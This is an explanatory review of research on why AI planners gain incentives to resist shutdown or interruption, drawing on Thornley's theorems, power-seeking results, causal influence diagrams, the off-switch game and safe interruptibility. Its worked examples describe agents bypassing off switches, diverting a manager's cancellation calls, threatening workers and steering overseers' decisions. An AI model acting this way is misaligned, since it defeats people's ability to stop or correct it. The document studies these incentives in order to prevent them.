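The theorem wouldn't apply to an agent that didn't care whether it shut down. Thornley's second theorem, which also assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, suggests that such indifference will be rare in useful agents. He imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with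 3, it must prefer a long run with 4 to that short run. For each of the 6 short runs, the agent can be indifferent between it and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. In each of those, it could gain by making the run longer or shorter.

Thornley contrasts this with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. MuZero does not represent the fact that people could shut it down and has no way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what they want. It resembles the planner whose model leaves out strikes.

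### Shutdown as a place to avoid

Thornley's setting includes someone who can press the shutdown button, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models no such person. In its main example, an agent at a junction can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay permanently. The left-hand room has only one, plus another that the agent can visit at most every second step.

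They define the power of a state, roughly, as the best score an agent could go on to get from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the reward in each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets that state's reward forever, and it averages 1/2. From a place in the right-hand room, the agent can choose the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3.

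Turner and colleagues compare shutdown with the alternatives by reassigning the same rewards to different states. In an example from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the shutdown state is worth 3 points a step, each place in the left-hand room 2 and each place in the right-hand room 1. A patient agent with these rewards shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, the agent goes right. If we instead swap the 3 with the 2 at the place where the agent can settle on the left, it goes left. Turner and colleagues prove that, over all such reassignments, going right is the best choice at least as often as shutting down. In this sense, most reward functions favour staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from perfect optimisers to many other decision procedures.

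Here too, shutdown is a state that the agent's own action leads to or away from, not something a person does to it. The theorem would hold equally if that state were a pit. Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. That follows only if the model also contains an action that stops people, as the warehouse model does.

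Thorstad has two objections to counting states. First, the result depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. If we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent cannot leave and in which it only counts sheep, the same theorem favours entering Dreamland. If agents would enter it, shutdown resistance is easy to fix. If they would instead recognise that Dreamland amounts to being shut down, counting states is not a good guide to their behaviour. Second, an agent maximises its own rewards, so what it would do if those rewards were shuffled matters little.

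These objections seriously weaken any forecast about agents in general. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that only a model of responding people gives a planner a reason to prevent interruption. A planner that models interruption as random has such a reason if its objective favours staying on and one of its actions leads away from shutdown. This example doesn't show how many other objectives would give a planner the same reason.

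### Tracing the path from decision to interruption

The first premise is that a planner tries to change an event only if its model links its actions to that event. This premise has an exact counterpart in *causal influence diagrams*. In these diagrams, one node stands for the planner's decision, another for its score (its utility), and the rest for everything else that matters. An arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*, a reason to influence a variable because doing so raises the score.

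To test for a control incentive on a variable X, we suppose that the planner follows the best policy but X takes the value it would have had under a different decision, while the decision's other effects stay the same. If the expected score changes, the planner has a control incentive on X. In the warehouse, the best policy is to press the button, which scores 38. If the robot still walked the 12-step route but the tile behaved as if the robot had not pressed the button, the expected score would be 0.5 × 38 + 0.5 × (−100) = −31. The 69-point difference comes entirely from the robot's influence on the interruption.

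Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the score. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the score. To show that a path is enough, they construct a case in which each variable on it copies the one before, so that the score equals the decision and the decision affects the score only through X.

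The table shows the diagrams for three models of interruption.

| Model | Arrows | Path from decision through interruption to score? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | chance → interruption → score; decision → score | No |
| Noise with a disabling action | chance → interruption → score; decision → interruption; decision → score | Yes |
| Responding person | decision → what she observes → her choice → interruption → score; decision → score | Yes, through her choice |

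In the fixed-noise diagram, the planner would benefit if it could prevent strikes, but none of its actions can do so. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once but usually cannot make that happen. The planner has a reason to act on a variable only if controlling it would be both useful and possible.

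So the premise about links holds. Without a path, a planner has no incentive to change an event, though it may still do so without trying. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose the importer's planner treats strikes as fixed noise but pays dockers a bonus for fast unloading. If the bonus also makes them less likely to strike, the planner lowers the chance of a strike, although its model gives it no reason to.

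A path in the diagram also shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues say their diagrams cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives. The warehouse diagram is the same whether a frozen run scores −100 or 41, but the robot takes the detour only in the first case.

### What else the planner needs

The planner must have an action that would prevent the interruption, or at least one that does so in its model. Without the button in the warehouse, the robot walks straight into the corridor, because an expected −29 is still better than −100 for standing still. Removing the button is easy for a robot with four moves, but if an agent can send emails and run code, listing every action that might affect a shutdown is much harder.

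Continuing must also be better than stopping by the planner's own objective. Thorstad points out that more money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, staying on might help with one of an agent's goals without being what the agent prefers overall. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects every agent to resist shutdown. But the importer's planner has no such competing concerns, because its objective contains only sales, freight charges and late fees.

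Thornley's first theorem assumes that manipulating the button takes no time or resources. A real attempt takes both, so it has to pass the earlier test for when lowering the chance of interruption is worthwhile. Thornley's third theorem addresses this for patient agents, which give up something now to get more later. Even a minimally patient agent will sometimes accept a worse result early on so that it can manipulate the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. A planner for a three-year construction project should therefore worry us more than one for a ten-minute delivery, other things being equal.

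Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog would prefer to eat something it has found in the street, but once he asks it to drop the thing, it prefers to drop it. He therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's setting, in which a person may request a shutdown. An agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent between complying with a request and defying it, so it breaks the condition that manipulating the button makes no difference in itself. The agent may also learn from the request about the dangers of carrying on.

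Thornley considered training agents to dislike manipulating the button, but he doubts anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, because we understand so little about what training produces. Thorstad answers that this training is necessary only if we assume the agent is otherwise unconcerned with human wishes. However, he is mainly interested in requests in which people warn of an existential catastrophe, which even a slightly considerate agent would have reason to heed, and a manager who cancels a furniture order gives no such warning.

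A preference for honouring requests can also leave a planner with a reason to avoid receiving them. Suppose the freight planner loses 200 points for defying a cancellation. Once the manager has cancelled, it stops, because stopping scores 20 and defying her scores 100 − 200 = −100. But suppose that beforehand it can divert her calls to a mailbox that nobody checks, losing 1 point. Diverting the calls scores 99, against 84 for leaving the phone alone, and the planner never defies a request because it never receives one. In stating the problem, Thorstad asks for agents that comply with requests and also don't try to prevent them, and a penalty for defiance secures only compliance.

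### Influence over a person's decision

The original claim may still be right about preventing a person from deciding to interrupt. Pressing the button in the warehouse stops a decision from taking effect, but it doesn't change the decision itself. The planner has a reason to influence whether a person decides to interrupt only if its model contains a path that runs through her decision, and neither fixed noise nor noise with a disabling action contains one.

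The model of that path can be very simple, though. Suppose we estimate from records of past disputes that talks lower the chance of a strike from 20 to 10 per cent. The talks still cost 6, so the plan with talks is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 − 6 = 86, which beats doing nothing. Any fall of more than 7.5 percentage points would make the talks worthwhile. To model the effect of talks, the planner needs two numbers, the chance of a strike with talks and the chance without them. It doesn't need an account of what the dockers want or believe, or of why talks work.

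Everitt and colleagues' best-known example has the same form. A system recommends posts to a user and earns a point for every click. Its posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the diagram allows a control incentive on the opinions. For instance, the system may do better by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The model treats the user's opinions as a variable that depends on the posts and on chance, and it gives the user no aims or plans.

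*Human Control (2023)* takes the same approach to shutdown itself. Its diagram places a human between two decisions by an AI system. The first decision can affect what the human does, which can affect whether the system then obeys, and so whether it shuts down. The human is an ordinary variable that follows a given rule, rather than a second decision-maker with an objective of her own.

Two numbers for the chance of a strike are enough to make such a rule a reactive model in the sense defined earlier. If "a model of responding people" means any reactive model, it is true, but only by definition, that influencing people requires one. The claim is false if the phrase means a model of people with aims and beliefs who reason about the planner.

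Leaving out people's responses can also lead a planner to favour the more hostile kind of prevention. In the model where dockers strike with probability 0.2 whatever anyone says to them, suppose the planner can also hire another crew for 10 to unload the ship during a strike. Hiring the crew makes the plan worth 100 − 10 = 90, while talks still bring it down to 78. A planner that treats the dockers' decision as pure chance therefore has good reason to replace them rather than talk to them.

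## What changes when the model contains people who respond

Once the planner's model lets the dockers respond to what it does, both talks and threats can raise its score, and the planner uses whichever raises it most. Researchers have studied this most closely in traffic, where interruptions are small and constant. For example, a driver who won't let a self-driving car into her lane delays its plan by a few seconds.

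### Cars that expect other drivers to brake

Self-driving cars traditionally predict where other drivers will go and then plan to stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues argue in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016) that this makes the cars defensive and hard for others to read. Their car instead predicts how a driver would respond to each manoeuvre it might make.

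Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, sets out the calculation in two steps. Let u_R be the car's planned controls over the next few moments, u_H the driver's, and R_R and R_H the scores that each of them is trying to maximise:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

In the first step, the driver takes the car's plan as given and chooses the response that is best for her. In the second, the car picks the plan that scores best once her response is included. It carries out the first action of that plan, observes what happens and plans again. The modelled driver doesn't try to influence the car, which avoids an endless regress of two planners modelling each other. The team estimated R_H by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from people's behaviour what they were trying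 to achieve.

Suppose that merging behind another car scores 70, while merging ahead of it scores 100 if the other driver brakes and −400 if she doesn't. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle predicts that she will hold her speed, so it scores merging ahead at −400 and merges behind. If its model instead gives a 98 per cent chance that she will brake, the expected score for merging ahead is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × (−400) = 90, and the car merges ahead. Merging ahead is the better choice only if she brakes more than 94 per cent of the time, so the car's safety now depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

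Sadigh and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a car that merges behind another driver under the obstacle model and ahead of them under the response model. In other scenarios, their car blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that a driver would go first. The planner found these manoeuvres by searching for a high score, without anyone programming them as signals.

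In the user study, people drove the other car in a simulator. Dragan reports that the robot car scored significantly higher when it planned with the response model than when it treated people as obstacles. That score was the car's own and did not measure whether the drivers were better off. A later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer.

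A model can give drivers goals without letting them respond. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, use three models of a driver. In the simplest, she keeps her present speed and heading. In the next, she pursues a goal without regard to the robot car, so her behaviour is still exogenous. The most complex also includes the car's influence on her, represented by a derivative: the change in her controls for a small change in the car's. The car needs this term to merge confidently into a tight gap. Much of the time the term makes little difference, so the car uses a simpler model until the extra accuracy is worth the computing time.

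Simulations can exaggerate the benefit. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019), a car that modelled another driver's aims and responses was the fastest to merge ahead of her and scored highest, while a car using a rival method usually waited for her to pass. But the simulated driver behaved as the winning model assumed and received the car's plan in advance, whereas real drivers have to guess it.

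Drivers also differ from one another, which gives the car a reason to test them. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car can act to learn a driver's style or how attentive she is, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see whether she yields. The planner's objective includes a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about her. This is close to the Type II uncertainty of stochastic programming, because the car's action reveals what sort of driver she is without changing it, although inching forward also affects what she does next.

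### Drivers who learn about the car

The response function u_H* does not account for a driver's memory of earlier encounters with the car. In the experiments of *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), 45 people online and 10 in person shared a simulated road with an autonomous car for 36 trials each, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car planned as a leader, on the assumption that each driver would respond in the way that maximised the score displayed on her screen. People yielded at first, but over time they learned to ignore or avoid the car.

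*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports that online drivers passed the car significantly more often by the end, and that drivers in person learned to anticipate it and keep out of its way. The car's method of influence had not changed, but the drivers' decisions had come to depend on their past encounters with it, which the car's model left out. A planner that influences people successfully in the first week may therefore be relying on a response that its own behaviour is weakening. The union may adapt in the same way if the importer threatens to leave the port before every pay round but never leaves.

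Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, fitted linear formulas that predict a human driver's acceleration from the behaviour of the driver's car and an automated car. In their simulator data, drivers' responses differed significantly depending on whether the automated car yielded, refused to yield or adapted to the driver. A planner that used an average response estimated from encounters with yielding cars could therefore mispredict how drivers would respond if its own car refused to yield.

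### Charging the planner for the trouble it causes

Better models of drivers made cars more aggressive, as Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, observe. A selfish objective did little harm while cars merely kept out of people's way, but it became a problem once cars could predict that people would brake for them. Sun and colleagues keep the response model and change the objective. Their car minimises

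its own cost + λ × max(0, the driver's cost − her cost in an alternative case)

where λ sets how much the car cares about the driver's inconvenience. The car pays for making her worse off than in the alternative case and gets no bonus for making her better off.

In their simulations of a lane change, the selfish car merged ahead with a small gap and made the driver brake. As λ increased, the car left more room, until the driver could hold her speed. When she started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed and merged behind her. At an intersection, the selfish car turned left at once, while the courteous one waited for the other driver to pass. In the merging example above, if braking lowers the driver's score by 25 points and the car counts that loss in full, the score for merging ahead falls from 90 to 90 − 0.98 × 25 = 65.5, so the car merges behind her, which scores 70.

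The robot car's behaviour can depend on which alternative is used to measure its courtesy. Sun and colleagues consider three, in which the car is absent, does everything it can to help, or carries on as before. In one of their examples, a driver is turning right as the robot car approaches from her left. Under either of the first two alternatives, a courteous car slows down to let her go. Under the third it goes first, because she would have had to wait for it anyway, so it incurs no penalty for making her wait. A car could therefore keep driving towards people in its path and still count as courteous by this measure.

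Courtesy also depends on the response model, because a planner that assumes the driver will never brake cannot account for how braking would inconvenience her. Sun and colleagues also found that including courtesy brought their predictions significantly closer to recorded human driving, which suggests that real drivers already consider other people's inconvenience. But their simulations assume that the car knows the driver's objective function, so asking actual drivers is a useful check. A case study in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) includes drivers' ratings and sense of safety, and uses encounters between two human drivers as its baseline.

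### Guarding against someone who chooses where to strike

Modelling people who respond changes how a planner spends on protection, as well as how it pushes ahead with its plan. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares how best to divide a limited budget among sites when chance decides which site suffers and when an adversary does. If chance decides, the best policy concentrates the money on priority sites, where it has the most effect. If an adversary decides, the best policy spreads the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy divides the budget proportionally, which is the common practice.

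Suppose the importer has two terminals, North and South, and a stoppage at either would cost it 100. It has a budget of 60 for backup arrangements, and each unit spent at a terminal cuts the cost of a stoppage there by 1. Exactly one stoppage will occur. In past records, 70 per cent of stoppages were at North and 30 per cent at South.

If those odds are fixed, a unit spent at North saves 0.7 on average and a unit spent at South saves 0.3, so all the money should go to North. But suppose the union can see where the backup is and will stop the terminal where a stoppage costs the importer more.

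| Spending at North and South | Expected loss at fixed odds | Loss if the union picks the costlier terminal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 0 | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100 = 58 | 100 |
| 42 and 18 | 0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 82 = 65.2 | 82 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 70 = 70 | 70 |

A planner that treats the union's behaviour as random expects to lose 58 but loses 100, because its spending makes South the better target. Splitting the money instead raises the expected loss by 12 if the odds really are fixed, but reduces the loss by 30 if the union responds to the spending.

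Backup arrangements limit the harm from a strike, and in a reactive model they can also prevent one. If the union thinks a strike is worthwhile only when it costs the importer at least 75, the even split leaves no terminal worth stopping, so the union doesn't strike. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make a related point about deterrence, which matters a great deal in security but has no role in assessing the safety of a machine.

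Protection can also provoke more effort from the other side. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models an attacker who chooses his effort after seeing the defence. More defence can lead him to try harder, to offset his lower chance of success, or to try less, because attacking is no longer worthwhile. A simple formula that fits the paper's assumptions shows both effects. Let the chance of damage be a/(a + d), where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's spending, and let success be worth 100 to the attacker. His best effort is then 10√d − d, which rises until d reaches 25 and then falls.

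| Defender's spending | Attacker's best effort | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

If the attacker kept his effort at 16, raising the defence from 4 to 25 would cut the chance of damage to 39 per cent. Because he tries harder, it falls only to 50 per cent. A storm would not respond, so a planner that treats the attacker as a storm overestimates how much the first 21 units of added defence reduce the risk. At higher levels of defence, it underestimates the benefit because it overlooks the point at which the attacker gives up.

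Brown and Cox were answering a claim by Ezell and colleagues that probabilities of terrorist attack pose no fundamentally different problem from those of natural disasters or engineering failures. In one of their counterexamples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and always chooses the one in the middle, since the top two may be well guarded and the bottom two may be too hard. Any ranking is then wrong, because the attack it places third is the one he chooses. If he instead trusts the experts and attempts whatever they rank as most likely to succeed, any ranking comes true, even one made at random.

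Their numerical example is less damaging to the use of fixed probabilities than it first appears. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has 60. A success kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. A defender who expects the attacker to choose the likelier plan will put everything into guarding against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, he chooses B 60 per cent of the time and otherwise falls back on A. Guarding against B alone then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 expected lives, while guarding against both saves

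0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

This attacker cares only about whether the attack succeeds. The defences reduce deaths but not the chance of success, so his choice doesn't depend on what the defender does. A model with fixed odds of 60 per cent for B and 40 for A would give the right answer. The naive defender wrongly put the odds at 100 and 0 by forgetting that the attacker could learn something first. If the attacker cannot learn much, Brown and Cox agree that the defender should concentrate on B. So an intelligent opponent is not by itself a reason for a planner to spread its defences.

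An attacker who can research both plans succeeds more often than one who can research neither, although he attacks less often. They add that better-informed attackers may be less dangerous, because this attacker gives up 28 per cent of the time. But every attack he makes succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 72 per cent. An attacker who can research neither plan always attacks with B and succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

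Opponents who reason can also choose when to act. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until his chance of success is high enough, and who succeeds more often the more patient he is. Suppose a strike costs an importer 80 in an ordinary week and 400 in each of the four weeks before Christmas. Even if the number of strikes per year is the same, a strike in a random week costs about 105 on average, while one that the union times for the greatest effect costs 400.

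When a planner cannot tell what the other side will know, Brown and Cox recommend considering every set of probabilities consistent with the evidence and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. That is sensible against someone who wants to do harm, but most people who interrupt a planner don't want to. The dockers want better pay, and the manager who cancels an order may have lost the customer. A planner that models them all as adversaries will use resources to guard against attacks that nobody intends, and it will miss the possibility that a person stops it for a good reason.

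### Reasons to leave the off switch alone

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the *off-switch game* to study that possibility. A robot is considering an action whose value depends on what a person wants, but it isn't sure what she wants. It can act at once, which amounts to bypassing the off switch, or shut itself down. It can also propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

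Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and being switched off is worth 0. The person knows which case it is and stops only the bad one. We can compare her with a switch that fires at random 40 per cent of the time, as often as she stops the action.

| Robot's choice | Good case (probability 0.6) | Bad case (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
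| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait, with the random switch | 6 | −6 | 1.2 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot thinks interruption is random, bypassing the switch raises its score from 1.2 to 2. If it thinks the person stops only harmful actions, bypassing the switch lowers its score from 6 to 2. In this example, the robot has a reason to prevent interruption only when it treats interruption as random. Dragan describes the general result as a provable incentive for robots to accept human oversight when they interpret orders as information about what people want.

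The person isn't essential to the arithmetic, though. Suppose a wind gauge stops a crane on exactly the 40 per cent of days when lifting would be dangerous. Whether it trips has nothing to do with the planner's choices, so the stop is exogenous, yet waiting for the gauge is still worth 6. Waiting pays because the stop coincides with the cases in which going ahead would be bad. If S is 1 when a stop occurs and 0 otherwise, and U is the value of acting, then

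value of waiting = (1 − P(stop)) × E[U] − Cov(S, U)

The covariance Cov(S, U) is zero for the random switch, so the result is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. For both the person and the wind gauge, the covariance is −4.8, and subtracting it gives 1.2 + 4.8 = 6. People matter here because there is usually no instrument that measures what they want.

A person who responds to the planner can also make waiting worse than random interruption would. Suppose a rival firm's manager vetoes the action two-thirds of the time when it is good for the importer and never when it is bad. Like the random switch, she stops it 40 per cent of the time, but waiting is now worth 0.6 × 10/3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2. The planner therefore has a stronger reason to get round her than the random switch. The off-switch game removes the planner's reason to prevent interruption only if the person's decisions are good by the planner's own objective.

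### Mistaken people and confident planners

Even a well-meaning person makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability ε in each case, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

which beats acting at once whenever ε is below 0.4. The robot should therefore defer even to someone who is wrong a third of the time. Acting at once is the wrong choice 40 per cent of the time, and each wrong choice costs 10, whether it means doing harm or missing something good.

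With these payoffs, a robot that thinks the action is more likely good than bad should defer if the person's error rate is lower than the probability it assigns to the action being bad. A robot that puts this probability at 5 per cent will override anyone who errs more than 5 per cent of the time, and one that is certain the action is good will override anyone who errs at all.

The robot may choose to act without waiting for the person even when its confidence is unjustified. Suppose the action is good only 60 per cent of the time, but the robot believes the figure is 95, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. The robot estimates that acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5. As the robot overrates its judgement more, it needs the switch more but sees less reason to leave it alone.

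The philosopher Sven Neth raised two further objections in 2025. A robot might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people want. The game relies on the principle that free information never lowers the expected score of someone who will use it well. That holds for a planner that maximises an expected score and expects to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability, but a designer could build one that follows other rules. The second objection can apply even to a planner that meets both conditions. If it suspects that the manager cancels jobs to please her own boss, it may conclude that her cancellations are weak evidence of what she wants. In the calculation above, that suspicion works like a higher ε.

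Waiting also takes time. At the original odds, waiting for the perfect stopper is worth 4 more than acting at once, before counting the delay. The robot would therefore wait an hour for her if the delay reduced the plan's value by 3, but not by 5. A planner that is 95 per cent sure would wait only if the reduction were at most 0.5.

### A request as evidence

The off-switch game concerns an action that the robot has not yet taken. Thorstad applies similar reasoning to a request to stop work already under way. When a person asks an agent to shut down, the agent should become more confident that she will press the button, and it should also revise its view of what will happen if it carries on. A request is a credible sign of danger, he argues, and a stronger one if people can express how worried they are. Thornley's theorem assumes an agent that has no objection to manipulating the button in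 itself, but after such a request that agent may expect the manipulation to have bad consequences.

In the freight job, finishing is worth 100 and stopping is worth 20. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the sofas are a fire hazard, in which case delivering them would score −1,000. The manager calls to cancel in 90 per cent of cases where they are dangerous and in 5 per cent of cases where they are safe. Before any call, carrying on is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. After a call, the probability of danger is

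0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.15

so carrying on is worth about −69, and the planner stops willingly.

It also has no reason to divert her calls, because they can give it a useful warning. With the phone connected, the plan is worth 0.0585 × 20 + 0.9405 × 100 − 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 94.2. Diverting the calls takes off 1 point and leaves it with 88. By contrast, the planner that merely lost points for defying a cancellation did better by diverting calls.

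A request to stop is weaker evidence of danger when people often make it for other reasons. If the manager cancels 60 per cent of safe deliveries for other reasons, her call raises the probability of danger only from 1 to about 1.5 per cent. Carrying on is then worth about 84, so the planner has a reason to resist her even when the delivery is dangerous.

The planner's objective must also take into account what the request reveals. If it leaves out harm to customers and the importer would never have to pay for a fire, the −1,000 disappears and the planner has no reason to stop when the call comes. Thorstad reasonably asks anyone who expects agents in general to be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, to defend that assumption. The freight planner is unconcerned because its objective was designed to leave out harm to customers.

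### Asking first, and plans that people accept

Much of what a planner can do with a model of people's responses is harmless or welcome. Suppose the importer can have its container unloaded at night, which makes the finished job worth 110 instead of 100. If the chance of a strike is 20 per cent either way, night work is worth 92 on average and day work 84, so the planner chooses night work. But if a better model predicts that the dockers will strike 40 per cent of the time over night work and 10 per cent of the time over day work, night work is worth 74 and day work 92. The planner then chooses day work, which the dockers prefer, even though its objective gives their preferences no weight.

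Asking the dockers first may be better still. The 40 per cent chance of a strike could be an average over two equally likely cases. In one, the dockers don't mind night work and the chance is 10 per cent. In the other, they hate it and the chance is 70 per cent. If a phone call costing 2 would reveal which case holds, the planner could choose nights in the first, worth 101, and days in the second, worth 92. The average, less the cost of the call, is 94.5. In the model with fixed odds, the call would never be worth making, because nothing the dockers said would change the planner's forecast.

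Robots can also adjust to people without asking. Dragan describes a study in which 234 people worked online with a robot avatar on route-planning puzzles. One version of the robot kept to its original plan for the team whatever its partner did, and another replanned each time the person reached a target. Teams with the adaptable robot finished significantly faster, and people preferred it, especially at first. In another study, a robot handed people objects to put away. People tend to take an object in the way that is most comfortable at that moment, even if they must twist an arm later to put it down. The robot therefore chose how to hold the object so that the comfortable grip was also a good one for the rest of the task.

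The robot in the handover study had the same goal as the person, but the freight planner and the dockers have different goals. Suppose the planner could cut the chance of a strike over night work to 5 per cent by threatening to move all the importer's freight to another port, and the threat had no downside for the planner. That plan is worth 0.95 × 110 + 0.05 × 20 = 105.5, which is 11 more than asking first. A planner that models the dockers accurately and whose objective covers only the container will make the threat.

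A courtesy term could reverse the planner's choice if the threat harms the dockers enough and the planner gives that harm enough weight. But the result again depends on the alternative used for comparison. A threat that forces the dockers to accept night work makes them worse off than if the importer had never asked for it. If they already work nights for the importer and the alternative is that this continues, the planner may count no harm in keeping them there.

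## How learning methods absorb or ignore interruptions

The planners discussed so far use models that people wrote. Many systems instead learn by trial and error. These systems may have no model of people, but they can still adapt to them because human interruptions change the rewards that follow the systems' actions.

### One overridden step

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them. One common method keeps a table of *action values*. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and carrying on sensibly from there. After each step, the learner moves the entry part of the way towards a new estimate:

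new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × value of the next state)

Here r is the reward just received, α is the learning rate, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning and Sarsa differ only in how they value the next state, s′. Q-learning uses the highest entry for s′, while Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually comes next.

Suppose a learning system books the importer's containers. At Port A it can unload a container, which its table values at 100, or hold it, which the table values at 20. Booking Port A therefore also has a value of 100. One day the system books Port A and is about to unload when the manager overrides it and holds the container. With a learning rate of 0.1, no discount and no booking fee, the entry for booking Port A becomes

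Q-learning: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 100

Sarsa: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92

Q-learning still learns from what follows an override that holding a container is worth about 20, but it values Port A as if the system will be free to unload next time. If the manager overrides one container in five, Sarsa's value for Port A settles around 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84, the same as the freight job's value with a 20 per cent chance of a strike. If Port B is worth 90 and nobody intervenes there, Sarsa switches to Port B, while Q-learning keeps booking Port A and earns 6 less per container.

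The manager appears nowhere in Sarsa's table, but the 84 includes the effect of her decisions. It would also include her responses to what the system does. Suppose she overrides only 5 per cent of containers when the system sends her a long report that she has no time to read. Booking Port A with the report then averages 96, and Sarsa will learn to send it. The system has learned to influence her decision by averaging past rewards, without representing what she wants or even that she exists.

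### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to stop a learner from adapting in this way. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its designers gave outdoor work the higher reward because it matters more.

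They propose to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. While someone is interrupting the agent, it follows an *interruption policy*, such as stepping back from a cliff edge, and its learning algorithm treats the resulting actions as its own. The chance that it takes action a is then

θ × I × (chance of a under the interruption policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (chance of a under its own policy)

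where I says whether the situation calls for an interruption and θ is the probability that the agent obeys when it does. A policy is *safely interruptible* if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, there is some schedule of θ rising to 1 under which the agent still learns to act as well as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Their counterexample for Sarsa has two states. In the first, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0.9 per step, or take an action that gives a reward of 1 but leads to the second state, where people sometimes force it to do something that gives no reward. Rewards lose half their value with each step of delay. Without interruptions, the action with reward 1 is worth 2 in the long run and staying put is worth 1.8. If people interrupt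 at least half the time, that action is worth less than 1.75, so a learner that counts interruptions stays in the first state. It avoids being interrupted, although it may know nothing about why the interruptions happen.

Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with one small change, which is to update its table using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa. They also show that a theoretical agent that learns to act well in any deterministic, computable environment can be made safely interruptible in a weaker sense, though no computer could run this agent.

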